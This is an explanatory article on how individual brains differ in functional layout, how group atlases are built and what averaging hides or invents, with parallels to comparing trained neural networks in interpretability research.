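# Individual brain variability, group-level maps, and what they suggest for generalizing from one AI model to many

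## Why is it hard to compare two brains, or two trained networks?

Individual brain variability is the variation between people in the layout of brain function. Almost everyone has patches of cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, that respond to language or to faces, but the position, size and shape of these patches differ from person to person. Neuroscientists usually want to study human brains in general, but they can scan only particular ones. Some neuroscientists average many brains into a group atlas, a map they apply to new people by position. Others map each person separately, or match brains by how they respond to the same pictures and films, wherever in the cortex the responses occur.

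Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained neural networks compute their outputs, have a similar difficulty. They mostly analyze one network at a time, and two networks that do the same job equally well can differ inside. Both fields have a correspondence problem because researchers have to decide which part of one system to compare with which part of another.

### What functional MRI measures

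Much of the evidence on human brain variability comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local blood supply rises by more than they need. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that blood flow rises by 30–50% but oxygen use by only 10–15%. Deoxygenated hemoglobin distorts the magnetic field around it, so when the extra blood flushes it out, the image brightens slightly at that spot. This change in brightness is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

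The change is small, typically 0.6–0.8% of the baseline brightness, and slow, peaking four to six seconds after the neural activity and returning to baseline after 12 to 20 seconds. Breathing, heartbeat and tiny head movements also change the signal in ways that can be mistaken for brain activity, and the signal can disappear near the sinuses and ear canals.

A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small boxes usually 2 to 4 millimeters on a side, and records one number per voxel every couple of seconds. Each number pools signals from a very large population of neurons. Because the cortex is a folded sheet, many researchers then transfer the data from voxels to a mesh of surface points (vertices) that follows the folds. Two places on opposite walls of a groove can be close together in the head but far apart along the sheet. *Geometric effects of volume-to-surface mapping of fMRI data* explains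 that smoothing the data along the mesh keeps their signals from mixing. People in the scanner either perform a task or rest. Researchers often use resting scans to compute functional connectivity, the correlation over time between activity at two places in the brain.

Even a clean BOLD signal can be hard to interpret. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen use alongside the ordinary signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and other tasks. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. When the team pooled voxels into larger areas, rises in the signal matched rises in oxygen use fairly well. Falls in the signal did not come with a reliable fall in oxygen use.

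### Lining brains up by their anatomy

To compare people's brains, researchers start with anatomical alignment, in which software warps each brain to a standard shape so that the same coordinates mark roughly the same place in everyone. Volume-based alignment stretches the three-dimensional image until its tissue boundaries match those of a template. Surface-based alignment shifts the cortical sheet until its ridges and grooves match the template's.

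Aligning the anatomy of two brains does not guarantee that their functional areas will line up. Folding patterns vary considerably between people, and the borders of functional areas also vary relative to the folds. Coalson, Van Essen and Glasser (2018), in *The impact of traditional neuroimaging methods on the spatial localization*, measured how well areas overlapped after brains were aligned in several ways. They used maps of 360 cortical areas in each of 210 people, which a classifier had drawn from each person's own scans. For each area, they found the point where it overlapped in the largest share of people. With a standard volume-based method, that share averaged 70%. Over about two-thirds of the cortex, no single area covered a given point in even half of the people. Regions with stable folds, such as the central sulcus, aligned well, while alignment was poorest where folding varies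 most.

A surface-based method raised the average to 94%, the best alignment in the comparison. The method uses folds only for a first rough fit, then aligns brains on other features that follow the borders of areas more closely, including resting-state networks. Because it relies partly on functional data, the 94% overstates how well anatomy alone aligns brains.

Even after alignment, people's language areas overlap only partly. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, collected scans of 806 people who read or heard sentences and, for contrast, nonwords or degraded speech. In each person they marked the 10% of voxels that responded most strongly to language. With volume-based alignment, no voxel was marked in more than 82% of people; with surface-based alignment, the highest figure was 90%. Wolna, Wright and colleagues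 (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, marked 20% of voxels in 706 native English speakers and still found no voxel that was marked in more than about 78% of them. Noise probably explains some of the mismatch between people, since most of Lipkin and colleagues' participants did only two runs of about six minutes each. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, given how much the borders move in Coalson and colleagues' maps.

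A miss of this kind can change the meaning of a result. Wolna and colleagues point out that any large anatomical structure contains several areas with different functions, so a coordinate inside one person's language network can fall in an unrelated network in another person. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a mismatch at finer scales, where different brains encode the same information in voxel-by-voxel patterns whose spatial layout on the cortex is particular to each individual.

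### The same problem in trained networks

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or artificial neuron, takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Many networks then replace any negative sum with zero. The result for a given input is the unit's activation. *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page from Bau Lab, gives a toy example in which a unit with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its activation is 0.67. A large model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well.

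Nothing fixes the order of the units within a layer. Let $x$ be the input to a layer, $W$ its matrix of weights, $\mathrm{ReLU}$ the rule that sets negative numbers to zero, and $V$ the weights of the next layer. Now shuffle the units with a permutation matrix $P$ and shuffle the columns of $V$ to match. The output does not change at all:

$$V P^{\top}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(P W x) = V\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W x)$$

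The $n$ units in a layer can be arranged in $n!$ equivalent orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units. So the fifth unit in one network has no special relation to the fifth unit in another.

Renumbering the units is the smaller part of the problem. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed fixes the run's random choices. Training the same design on the same data with a different seed produces a sibling network with different weights, and in general no reordering of units makes the two identical.

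Most current work concerns language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). An important component of these models is the attention head, which computes, for each token, how much information to bring in from each of the tokens before it. Researchers also use three terms for what they hope to find, or to find it with:

- A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activity that stands for something. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, give as examples an ear detector in an image model and the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Features need not coincide with single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.
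- A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that the components must be causally responsible for a particular behavior, so activity that merely accompanies the behavior does not qualify.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that researchers train on a network's activity to split it into many features, few of them active at once. SAEs have seeds too. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the SAE's own seed changes.

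Even before anyone compares two networks, two researchers who apply the same SAE recipe to the same network can get different lists of features. This problem has no close parallel in anatomy.

Siblings can also differ in which layer does a particular job. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how the small language model Pythia-14M tells apart the senses of ambiguous words. They found that its siblings improved along very similar curves, but the layer containing the key attention heads varied.

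### One case or a population

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who discovers two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, which link adjectives such as "quick" and "brown" to the noun "fox". The model has six layers of four heads each, and these are heads 1 and 2 in layer 4. The finding is a good description of Pythia-14M but has almost no content as a claim about language models in general, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If somebody retrained the model from another seed, the noun phrase heads might be numbers 3 and 4, be in another layer, or not exist.

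Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses the term "model instance" for one trained network with its own architecture, training data and starting weights. To generalize from one instance to a population, a researcher needs a criterion for calling components in different networks "the same". Trott's minimum criterion is that the components do the same thing, even if they are in different places. The researcher must also say which networks the population contains, which is harder in interpretability than the equivalent task in neuroscience. Brain researchers sample unevenly (about 93% of the people in Lipkin and colleagues' language atlas were under 40), but they can name the population they want to represent. Nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be, and the models that exist reflect commercial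 and research interests.

Interpretability researchers still mostly aim for findings that hold across the population of models. He and colleagues list the universality of features and circuits across models among the field's main assumptions. But *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, a saved state from one moment of its training. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if networks share their features, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it from model to model. If networks mostly do not, researchers would have to pick a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

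Researchers would still need to generalize even if automated tools could soon analyze every new model from scratch. Trott argues that they would want a vocabulary for what the separately analyzed models have in common. More practically, trusting a tool on a new model is itself a generalization. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports on 61 language models with planted quirks, built with seven training methods on two base architectures. How easily four interpretability techniques exposed a quirk depended strongly on the training method, and the ranking of methods by difficulty rarely carried over to another architecture or family of quirks. A technique's success on one planted quirk is therefore weak evidence that it will expose the next.

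### Where brains and networks differ

Networks are in some respects far easier to study than brains, as Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains. Researchers can record every unit's response to any number of inputs, without noise, and the units stay the same between sessions. When two networks respond differently to an input, the difference is real, whereas two fMRI maps can differ because a subject moved. Researchers can also read all of a network's weights, while even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. They can switch off any unit, set it to a chosen value or rewrite part of the network, and see how the output changes.

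Different laboratories can study exactly the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to any particular neuron. This convenience may have encouraged the habit of studying single cases. Researchers build up detailed knowledge of one network, but the label "4c:447" would not identify the car detector in a retrained copy.

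For claims about populations, the most important advantage of networks over brains is that they can be retrained. A laboratory can train the same design from slightly different starting points as often as its budget allows, but nobody can grow the same person again. The Pythia suite, a family of open language models, offers nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Trott concedes that no such retrained versions are available for most models, so outside researchers can use this advantage mainly on small networks.

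Networks, however, have no shared anatomy. Human brains have the same major folds in much the same arrangement, which provides a rough first alignment. The layers of a network have a meaningful order, but the units within a layer do not. Networks also differ from one another in size and design more than human brains do. Two language models may have different numbers of layers, different numbers of heads per layer and different training text, and the heads in a layer of four cannot be matched one-to-one with those in a layer of sixteen.

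It is therefore unclear which brain methods carry over to networks, and for which kinds of claim. A researcher may want to support any of several different claims: that most networks contain a certain component, that it usually forms at a certain depth, that two networks represent the same inputs in a similar way, or that they reach their answers by the same mechanism. A method that relies on position has little to work with in a network, but one that relies on responses to shared inputs can at least be tried, with cleaner data than any scanner provides.

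## How is a group atlas of the brain made?

A group atlas divides the cortex into labeled pieces, and neuroscientists call this division a parcellation. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann drew the most famous early example in 1909 by looking for where the arrangement of cells changed. Some of his numbers remain in modern maps, as *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* points out, and "area 4" still means the primary motor cortex. But cell structure is only indirect evidence of function, and studying it under a microscope requires post-mortem tissue. Makers of functional atlases instead start from the activity of living brains.

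### From a thousand scans to seven networks

For *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (2011), Yeo, Krienen and colleagues scanned 1,000 healthy adults aged 18 to 35, who lay still with their eyes open. Each person had one or two scans of about six minutes each. The team split the sample into two groups of 500 with the same average age and made a separate atlas from each.

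The first step was anatomical alignment. Software reconstructed each person's cortical sheet, inflated it into a sphere and warped the sphere until its folds matched a common pattern. This put everyone's data on the same mesh of 18,715 points, about 4 millimeters apart. The team cites earlier tests in which this kind of alignment misplaced the primary visual cortex by as little as 2–3 millimeters, but some higher-order areas by 6–12.

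Next, for each person, the team correlated the activity at every mesh point with the activity at 1,175 reference points spread evenly over the cortex. A point's 1,175 correlations are its connectivity profile. To simplify the profiles, the team set the strongest tenth of each person's correlations to 1 and the rest to 0.

Then they averaged over people. Let $b^{(s)}_{vk}$ be the simplified value for mesh point $v$ and reference point $k$ in person $s$. The group profile is

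$$\bar{b}_{vk} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{s=1}^{500} b^{(s)}_{vk}$$

Each entry is the share of people in whom $v$ and $k$ are strongly correlated. The sum makes sense only if $v$ and $k$ refer to the same places in everyone, and aligning the brains makes this roughly true. Trained networks have no equivalent alignment step, so the same formula would average unrelated units.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the mesh points into groups. It started from a random assignment and moved points between groups until the profiles within each group were as similar as possible. It compared the patterns of the profiles and ignored the points' locations, so one network can consist of patches in several lobes.

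The researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance. Yeo and colleagues repeatedly clustered a random part of the data and checked how well the result predicted the clusters in the rest. The results were most stable with 7, 10, 12 and 17 networks. They focused on 7 networks for a coarse map and 17 for a fine one, and did not claim that any single number was correct. In the coarse map, the sensory and motor networks are compact and cover only 35% of the cortex. Most of the rest belongs to networks scattered across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. The 17-network map mostly splits the seven into smaller ones.

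The two halves of the sample agreed on the labels of 97.4% of points in the 7-network map and 97.0% in the 17-network map, and most of the uncertain points lay near borders. This is strong evidence that the average over 500 young adults is stable, but it doesn't show how closely any one person resembles that average. Systematic errors would also replicate, because both halves used the same type of scanner and the same processing. Yeo and colleagues identify a possible example in their coarser map, which puts movement and hearing regions in one network, perhaps only because the signal blurs across the groove between them.

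Clustering can also put a sharp boundary where connectivity changes gradually. The 17-network map divides the early visual cortex at about 4 degrees from the center of gaze, but the team found a smooth transition when they examined connectivity there directly.

The algorithm outputs a set of numbered clusters. Finally, researchers compare these clusters with earlier findings and give them names such as "default" or "dorsal attention".

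### Drawing borders from several kinds of evidence

An area in Brodmann's sense is one continuous patch of cortex, whereas a network can include several areas. Yeo and colleagues' somatomotor network, for example, includes Brodmann's areas 1 to 4 and parts of others. In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) set out to map areas. Earlier estimates of the number of areas ranged from about 50 per hemisphere, which was Brodmann's figure, to about 200.

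Most earlier maps relied on one property of the cortex. Glasser and colleagues combined four, using high-quality scans from a public collection, the Human Connectome Project:

- architecture, meaning the thickness of the cortex and its content of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibers
- function, from responses to seven tasks
- functional connectivity at rest
- the orderly layout of visual space within visual areas

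The team aligned the brains of 210 people with the surface-based method that later performed best in Coalson and colleagues' comparison, then averaged the maps of each property. An algorithm computed how steeply each property changed from point to point along the cortex. The team marked a candidate border where at least two properties changed steeply at the same place in both hemispheres. Two neuroanatomists discarded imaging artifacts and compared the candidates with published maps, and a second algorithm refined the borders.

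The atlas has 180 areas per hemisphere, of which 83 matched earlier reports and 97 were new. The team considers 180 a lower bound, since some of these probably contain several areas. In a separate group of 210 people, 96% of the borders separated areas that differed strongly on at least two of four kinds of measurement.

To find the areas in new people, Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier, a small neural network, on 112 maps of each person's cortex. For each area, it learned the combination of measurements that distinguishes the area from the cortex around it. In a new person, it scores every point within 30 millimeters of the area's position in the group map. It then assigns each point to the area with the highest score.

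The classifier found 96.6% of the areas in the second group of 210, but the standard was loose. The team counted an area as found if its size was between a third and three times that of the group version. Exact borders are less certain. Twenty-seven people had the full set of scans twice, and the typical overlap between a person's two maps was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. The group maps from the two sets of 210 people overlapped by 0.96.

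The classifier's main advantage is that it can handle unusual layouts. Area 55b, a small frontal patch that responds to language, normally lies between two areas involved in eye movements. In the first group of 210 people, 89% had this arrangement in the left hemisphere. In 4% the patch sat higher up, and in another 6% the two eye areas met in the middle and split it in two. Better alignment would not fix the split cases, because no smooth warping can join a divided area. The classifier correctly labeled the shifted and split versions in the examples that the neuroanatomists checked, and the unusual layouts reappeared when people returned for a second set of scans.

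### The assumption behind applying an atlas

The classifier needs several kinds of high-quality scan from each person. It is much easier to align a new brain to the template and read the labels off by position. Let $A(v)$ be the atlas label at position $v$, and $f_s(v)$ the area or network that actually occupies that position in person $s$ after alignment. Reading off labels is correct only if

$$f_s(v) = A(v) \quad \text{for every person } s \text{ and every position } v$$

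In words, each position must have the same function in everyone. Hardly anyone would defend this as literally true. Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues write in *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* (2024) that atlases based on folds probably perpetuate the misconception that "identical functions occur at identical locations across individuals". Coalson and colleagues' overlap measurements show how wrong the assumption can be, especially after volume-based alignment. Glasser and colleagues' classifier depends on the much weaker assumption that an area lies somewhere within its search region.

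### Atlases that give probabilities

A probabilistic atlas records how often the assumption holds. For each position, it gives the share of people in whom that position belongs to a given network:

$$p_k(v) = \frac{\text{number of people with } f_s(v) = k}{\text{number of people}}$$

Researchers make a probabilistic atlas by mapping the networks in each person first and then pooling the finished maps, the reverse of Yeo and colleagues' order. The atlas can therefore show disagreement between people as a percentage. The confidence maps that Yeo and colleagues published measure how well a point's average profile fits its cluster, not how much people disagree.

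The largest collection of this kind in the literature covered here is the MIDB Precision Brain Atlas, which Hermosillo and colleagues built at the Masonic Institute for the Developing Brain in Minnesota. It holds 53,273 individual maps from more than 9,900 people, because the team mapped the same people with several methods. Most of the data come from a long-term study of American children, who were 9 or 10 when scanned. One of the methods, template matching, compares a point's connectivity with each network's typical pattern and assigns the point to the network whose pattern is closest.

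Hermosillo and colleagues made separate probabilistic maps from two groups of about 3,000 children. For the frontoparietal network, the two maps were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.9996. Maps of individual children were noisier. In ten children with plenty of data, the team compared maps made from the first and second halves of each child's scan. These were much more alike than maps from different children, but their similarity averaged only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the apparent disagreement between people must be measurement noise.

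The team then tested whether it helps to use only regions where most people have the same network. They kept the places where at least 75% of children did, which left 80 regions. They compared these with the Gordon parcellation, a widely used group-average atlas of 333 regions. For each set of regions, they correlated the strength of every connection with three cognitive scores in random subsets of one group, then checked how well the resulting pattern matched that of the whole other group.

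With the high-agreement regions, fewer children were enough to reach the same level of agreement as a subset of 1,250 children with the Gordon regions: 873 for general cognitive ability, 702 for executive function, and 675 for learning or memory. Eighty regions picked at random from the Gordon atlas did about as well as the full atlas, so having fewer regions does not explain the gain.

Agreement about network labels may not fully explain why the results were reproducible. Another set of regions, which the team chose because several networks overlap there, gave even more reproducible results for executive function. The high-agreement regions also leave out much of the cortex, including parts of the prefrontal cortex where layouts vary most. Hermosillo and colleagues warn that the missing regions could be crucial for predicting behavior.

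The language atlas of Lipkin and colleagues is also probabilistic, but it uses scans taken during a task rather than at rest, and it covers a single network. Each voxel's value is the share of participants in whom it was among the 10% most responsive to language. A stricter cutoff could lower these shares but not raise them.

A low percentage may mean that many people lack the network, or that they have it a few millimeters away. A probabilistic atlas cannot distinguish between these on its own, because it shows how often a network occurs at each position, not where the network is in each person.

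### Shared names and starting guesses

Despite these problems, researchers use atlases constantly. A common set of regions lets one laboratory compare its result for area 55b with another's. Atlases also reduce tens of thousands of measurements to a few hundred, and averaging within a region reduces noise without blurring its borders, provided the borders are right. *Genetic control of dynamic brain network reconfiguration during working memory*, for example, takes its 360 regions from Glasser and colleagues' map. *Cortico-subcortical converging organization at rest* sorts 400 cortical regions into seven standard networks.

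An atlas also provides a starting guess when data on a person are scarce, which researchers can refine with whatever scans they have. Hermosillo and colleagues suggest using probabilistic maps to choose where to apply magnetic brain stimulation, a treatment for depression, in patients who have no individual map. Earlier work had found that the treatment works better at prefrontal points whose activity tends to fall when activity in a region deep in the frontal lobe rises. In scans of ten people, a point with a 75% probability of belonging to the frontoparietal network showed this relationship fairly consistently, while a nearby point with a 35% probability did not. The team did not stimulate anyone, so the clinical benefit is untested.

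Atlases are widely used, but researchers still disagree about the names of many brain networks. In a survey reported in *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* (Uddin, Betzel and colleagues, 2023), brain-imaging researchers named the networks in 93 pictures, mixed with seven decoys. More than 90% agreed on the clearest pictures of the somatomotor, visual and default networks, but agreement on the others was much lower. The 25 most disputed pictures included all the decoys, but also many that respondents most often called "salience", "default" or "frontoparietal". Only 77 people finished the survey, so the exact percentages matter less than the large difference in agreement between pictures.

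Some of the disagreement is only about names. Researchers have called networks in roughly the same frontal and parietal territory the central executive network, the multiple-demand system and the cognitive control network, among other names. But researchers also disagree about what counts as a network. Uddin and colleagues examined public maps that split brain activity into different numbers of components. The default network appeared as two pieces with 15 components, three with 50 and four with 100, and nothing in the data determines which of these should be called the default network.

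Uddin and colleagues, a working group of 22 specialists, could not agree on a standard list of networks. They recommend that authors report how much a new finding overlaps with one or more published atlases and avoid naming a network after a single mental function. Authors should also state how their participants differ from the people whose scans went into the atlas.

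## What does averaging over brains hide or invent?

Imagine five people whose brains line up perfectly, so the same five cortical sites can be compared in all of them. Each person has one patch of network A surrounded by network B, but the patch is at a different site in each.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | **A** | B | B | B | B |
| Person 2 | B | **A** | B | B | B |
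| Person 3 | B | B | **A** | B | B |
| Person 4 | B | B | B | **A** | B |
| Person 5 | B | B | B | B | **A** |
| Most common label | B | B | B | B | B |

Suppose five people each have an A patch at a different one of five sites, and B at the other four. A group map of the most common label at each site shows only B, although everyone has an A patch. A probabilistic atlas gives A a 20% share at every site, but it would do the same if one person had A at all five sites and the other four people had none. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look for A in each person before averaging. The average then correctly shows that 100% of people have an A patch.

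Averaging can also produce patterns that no individual brain has. Suppose a site belongs to network A in half of the people and to network B in the other half. Its average connectivity profile will show moderate correlations with both networks, so the site will look like a junction between them, even though it belongs to only one network in each person.

### The Midnight Scan Club

Researchers need good maps of individual brains to see how much averages miss. In *Precision functional mapping of individual human brains*, Gordon, Laumann and colleagues (2017) collected five hours of resting scans and six hours of task scans from each of ten adults aged 24 to 34. They started every session at midnight and named the dataset the Midnight Scan Club.

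The team mapped the networks in each person and compared the results with a group-average map. Several patches appeared in at least half of the ten people but were missing from the average:

- a patch of the salience network low on the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex, in seven people
- a patch of a visual network in the parietal lobe, in six
- a patch of the cingulo-opercular network toward the front of the frontal lobe, in five
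- a patch of the frontoparietal network in the cingulate cortex, on the inner wall of the hemisphere, in five (or six, according to the paper's discussion)

A patch found in seven people out of ten can vanish from an average because these patches are small and their positions vary, so there may be no single point where most people have one. The salience patch also lies in territory that researchers had long considered a core part of the default network. In one participant, the team compared two neighboring points there. One had the connections expected of the default network, while the other was uncorrelated or negatively correlated with that network's main regions. In the group average, the same two points had almost identical connections.

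The individual maps contained more than noise, since in eight of the ten people, responses to tasks fitted the borders of the person's own resting-state networks better than anyone else's. The function of the extra patches is still unclear. Some differences between people may also come from how regions are labeled. For example, the maps put a visual region called MT+ in a visual network for seven people and in the dorsal attention network for three, though its connectivity was broadly similar in all ten.

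The average also had a feature that none of the individuals had. Gordon and colleagues drew each brain as a graph in which strongly correlated regions pull each other together, as if by springs. In the graph of the ten-person average, the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks were in the center. Earlier group studies had found the same arrangement, which some researchers took as a sign that these networks integrate information from the rest of the brain. But in eight of the individual graphs, the networks outside the sensory and motor regions formed a rough ring with no network at its center. In the other two, they formed something closer to a line.

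The team favors the junction effect described above as the explanation. Frontoparietal regions vary in location more than most, so a single position in the average mixes signals from different networks in different people. This is plausible, but the team did not test it directly. The layout of such a graph also depends on how many weak connections the researcher discards, although the difference between rings and lines persisted at all but the most extreme settings.

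### Why researchers averaged in the first place

For a long time, averaging was the only practical way to get a clear picture. *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity* (Braga and Buckner, 2017) traces the custom to positron emission tomography, an older scanning method. Because it exposes people to radiation, researchers could not scan the same person repeatedly, so they combined data from many people to strengthen the signal.

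Functional MRI does not have this limit, but it is noisy, and most studies collected only 5 to 20 minutes of data per person. To measure how far short that falls, Gordon and colleagues computed a map from a random portion of one person's resting data and compared it with a map from a separate 70 minutes of the same person's data. They repeated this 1,000 times for each amount of data.

With less than 10 minutes of data, every measure the team tried was unreliable. Connection strengths took 30 minutes to correlate above 0.85 on average with those from the separate data. Network labels took 90 minutes to reach an average overlap of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. These times count only the data left after the team removed moments when the head moved. The results also exclude one participant who kept falling asleep and whose connectivity was much less reliable.

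Short scans can bias a measurement as well as add noise. Global efficiency, which reflects how few steps separate the regions of a graph, came out too high across the participants when scans had under 20 minutes of data. Adding more people would not fix this, because the estimates are all too high.

Averaging over people blurred or hid responses even in the motor cortex. When the team pooled all the task data from the ten people, the responses to moving the feet, hands and tongue were statistically strong but spread over large areas, including the white matter beneath the cortex. When they used only one session per person, to match the amount of data behind a single individual's map, very few responses were statistically significant.

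### A general-purpose zone that turns out to be patchy

The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, is important for planning and reasoning. In averaged scans, many tasks activate overlapping parts of it, so researchers have often described it as a broad, flexible region whose functions change gradually from place to place. But it is one of the regions where people differ most, so averaging is more likely to mislead there.

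*Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues, 2026) scanned ten people for about two hours at rest and six hours during tasks, then compared each person's map with a group map averaged from 37 other people. In the group map, the frontoparietal network covered 36% of the lateral prefrontal cortex and included one large continuous zone. In individuals, it covered 25% on average, usually in several pieces, and one of the ten had a large continuous zone like the one in the group map.

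A patchwork of other networks filled the rest of the space. To measure this, the team counted how many association networks (those outside the sensory and motor systems) lay within 6 to 14 millimeters of each point. The count averaged 3.4 in individuals and 2.5 in the group map.

Noise is unlikely to account for most of the patchiness, although it can also make a map look fragmented. The team discarded any region smaller than 50 square millimeters. Two participants had enough extra scans for the team to map each of them twice from separate data. Maps of the same person overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.34 for maps of different people. The main results also held in a separate dataset of six people, whom another team had scanned with a stronger magnet. In that dataset, the frontoparietal network covered 24% of the region.

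Some of the patchwork was the same from person to person. In all ten people, a patch of the cingulo-opercular network toward the front of the region was next to a patch of the dorsal attention network, and in nine it was also next to a patch of the language network. Five of the six people in the second dataset had the same three-network motif. In eight of the original ten, the motif was part of a larger cluster where all seven association networks came close together. The group average contained neither the motif nor the cluster, so averaging removed features that nearly everyone shared as well as individual quirks.

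Four of the ten people had patches of the language network inside what the group map marks as frontoparietal territory. These patches responded to language but not to a spatial memory task, while frontoparietal patches right beside them did the opposite. The team found no preference for language at matching locations in the other six people. Averaging all ten could make the same spot seem to handle both language and spatial memory.

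However, the general-purpose zone is partly real. Ladwig and colleagues also tested people on eight demanding tasks involving working memory, attention and the ability to ignore conflicting information. Different tasks activated similar spots within one person, with an average correlation of 0.58 between the activation maps, compared with 0.27 for the same task in different people. Each person seems to have prefrontal regions that take part in many kinds of hard task, but these regions are smaller and more scattered than in the group average, and their locations vary from person to person. *Category-biased patches encircle core domain-general regions in the human lateral prefrontal cortex* (Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues, 2025) describes a compatible layout from scans of 449 people and a second group of 37, with general-purpose regions at the core and more specialized patches around them.

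In Ladwig and colleagues' data, activity during the demanding tasks tended to be strongest near the borders between networks. This could mean that networks exchange information there, but signal spilling over from neighboring patches might explain part of the pattern. The team saw sharp boundaries in individuals, so they think the gradual changes in earlier maps came largely from smoothing and averaging.

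### Did averaging create part of the default network?

The default network is active when people are left to their own thoughts. Andrews-Hanna, Reidler and colleagues used group data to divide it into several components. One, a "midline core" on the inner surface of the brain, was active when people made decisions about themselves. Another, in the medial temporal lobe, was active when people imagined a scene from memory.

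Braga and Buckner scanned four people 24 times each and found that each person's default network consisted of two separate networks, A and B, which lay side by side in at least eight parts of the cortex. Network A was correlated with a region next to the hippocampus, and network B was not. They chose the locations for identifying the networks using half of each person's scans and confirmed the distinction in the other half. But when they applied one person's locations to another person's scans, they saw little sign of the two networks, because the networks were so close together that a small shift in position mixed them up.

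In *Parallel distributed networks resolved at high resolution reveal close juxtaposition*, Braga, Van Dijk and colleagues (2019) then looked closely at the midline in five more people. They scanned two of them 31 times each and the other three at higher resolution. The two networks occupied neighboring but almost completely separate regions there. Braga and colleagues suggest that group averaging blurs these regions into what looks like a meeting point, which other researchers had described as a hub for several networks.

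According to the review *Precision functional mapping of human memory systems* (2021), one of the default network's three proposed subsystems may be an artifact of averaging. Braga and colleagues' results make the midline core the most likely candidate. The older scheme had some basis, since *Functional specialization of parallel distributed networks revealed by analysis of trial-to-trial variation* notes that networks A and B share features with the subsystems proposed by group studies.

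The review also describes a region that is part of the standard picture but that many individuals seem to lack. The parietal memory network is supposed to have three main regions, but researchers using current methods can find one of them in only about half of people. Kwon and Braga found that in individuals the network extends into frontal areas that researchers usually assign to the salience network, and they propose treating the two as a single network.

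### Measure first, then average

The toy case at the start of this section can be put more formally. Let $m_s$ be the map of person $s$, and let $g$ be some measurement on a map, such as the number of patches. In general,

$$g\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} m_s\right) \neq \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} g(m_s)$$

On the left, the researcher averages the maps and then measures the result, while on the right, they measure each person's map and then average the measurements. In the toy case, let $m_s$ be 1 at the site where person $s$ has network A and 0 elsewhere, and let $g$ be 1 if any site has a value above one half and 0 otherwise. The left side is then 0 because the average map is 0.2 everywhere, and the right side is 1 because every individual map contains a 1.

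The two sides are always equal if $g$ is linear, as when $g$ is the mean signal within a fixed region. Drawing borders, counting patches and choosing the most common label are not linear, so it matters whether we average before or after doing them. The same problem arises in modeling single neurons, where averaging the parameters of several working models can give a model that behaves like none of them.

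A recent preprint allows a direct comparison of the two orders in real data. Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, studied sets of small, separate patches of cortex with strongly correlated activity, which they call chains. They found chains in all 27 people who had long scans, with an average of 137 chains per person and three or four patches in each chain. When they averaged the connectivity data of 1,015 people from the Human Connectome Project, most chains were impossible to identify.

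The size of the patches helps explain why. They averaged 176 square millimeters, so a round patch would be about 15 millimeters wide, and a shift of more than 7.5 millimeters would move it entirely off its original center point. Yeo and colleagues cite misalignments of 6 to 12 millimeters for some higher-order areas. One chain did survive averaging, probably because it runs along the motor strip, next to the central sulcus, where anatomical alignment works unusually well.

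The team then reversed the order. For each point in a person's cortex, they scored how closely the map of its connections resembled a set of chain-like patterns, and then averaged the scores over people. The averaged scores from the same 1,015 people now closely matched those from the 27 long-scan participants, with a correlation of 0.83. In 3,928 children from another large study, the correlation was 0.78. In all three groups, chains were most common in the frontal lobes and largely absent from the primary sensory and motor areas.

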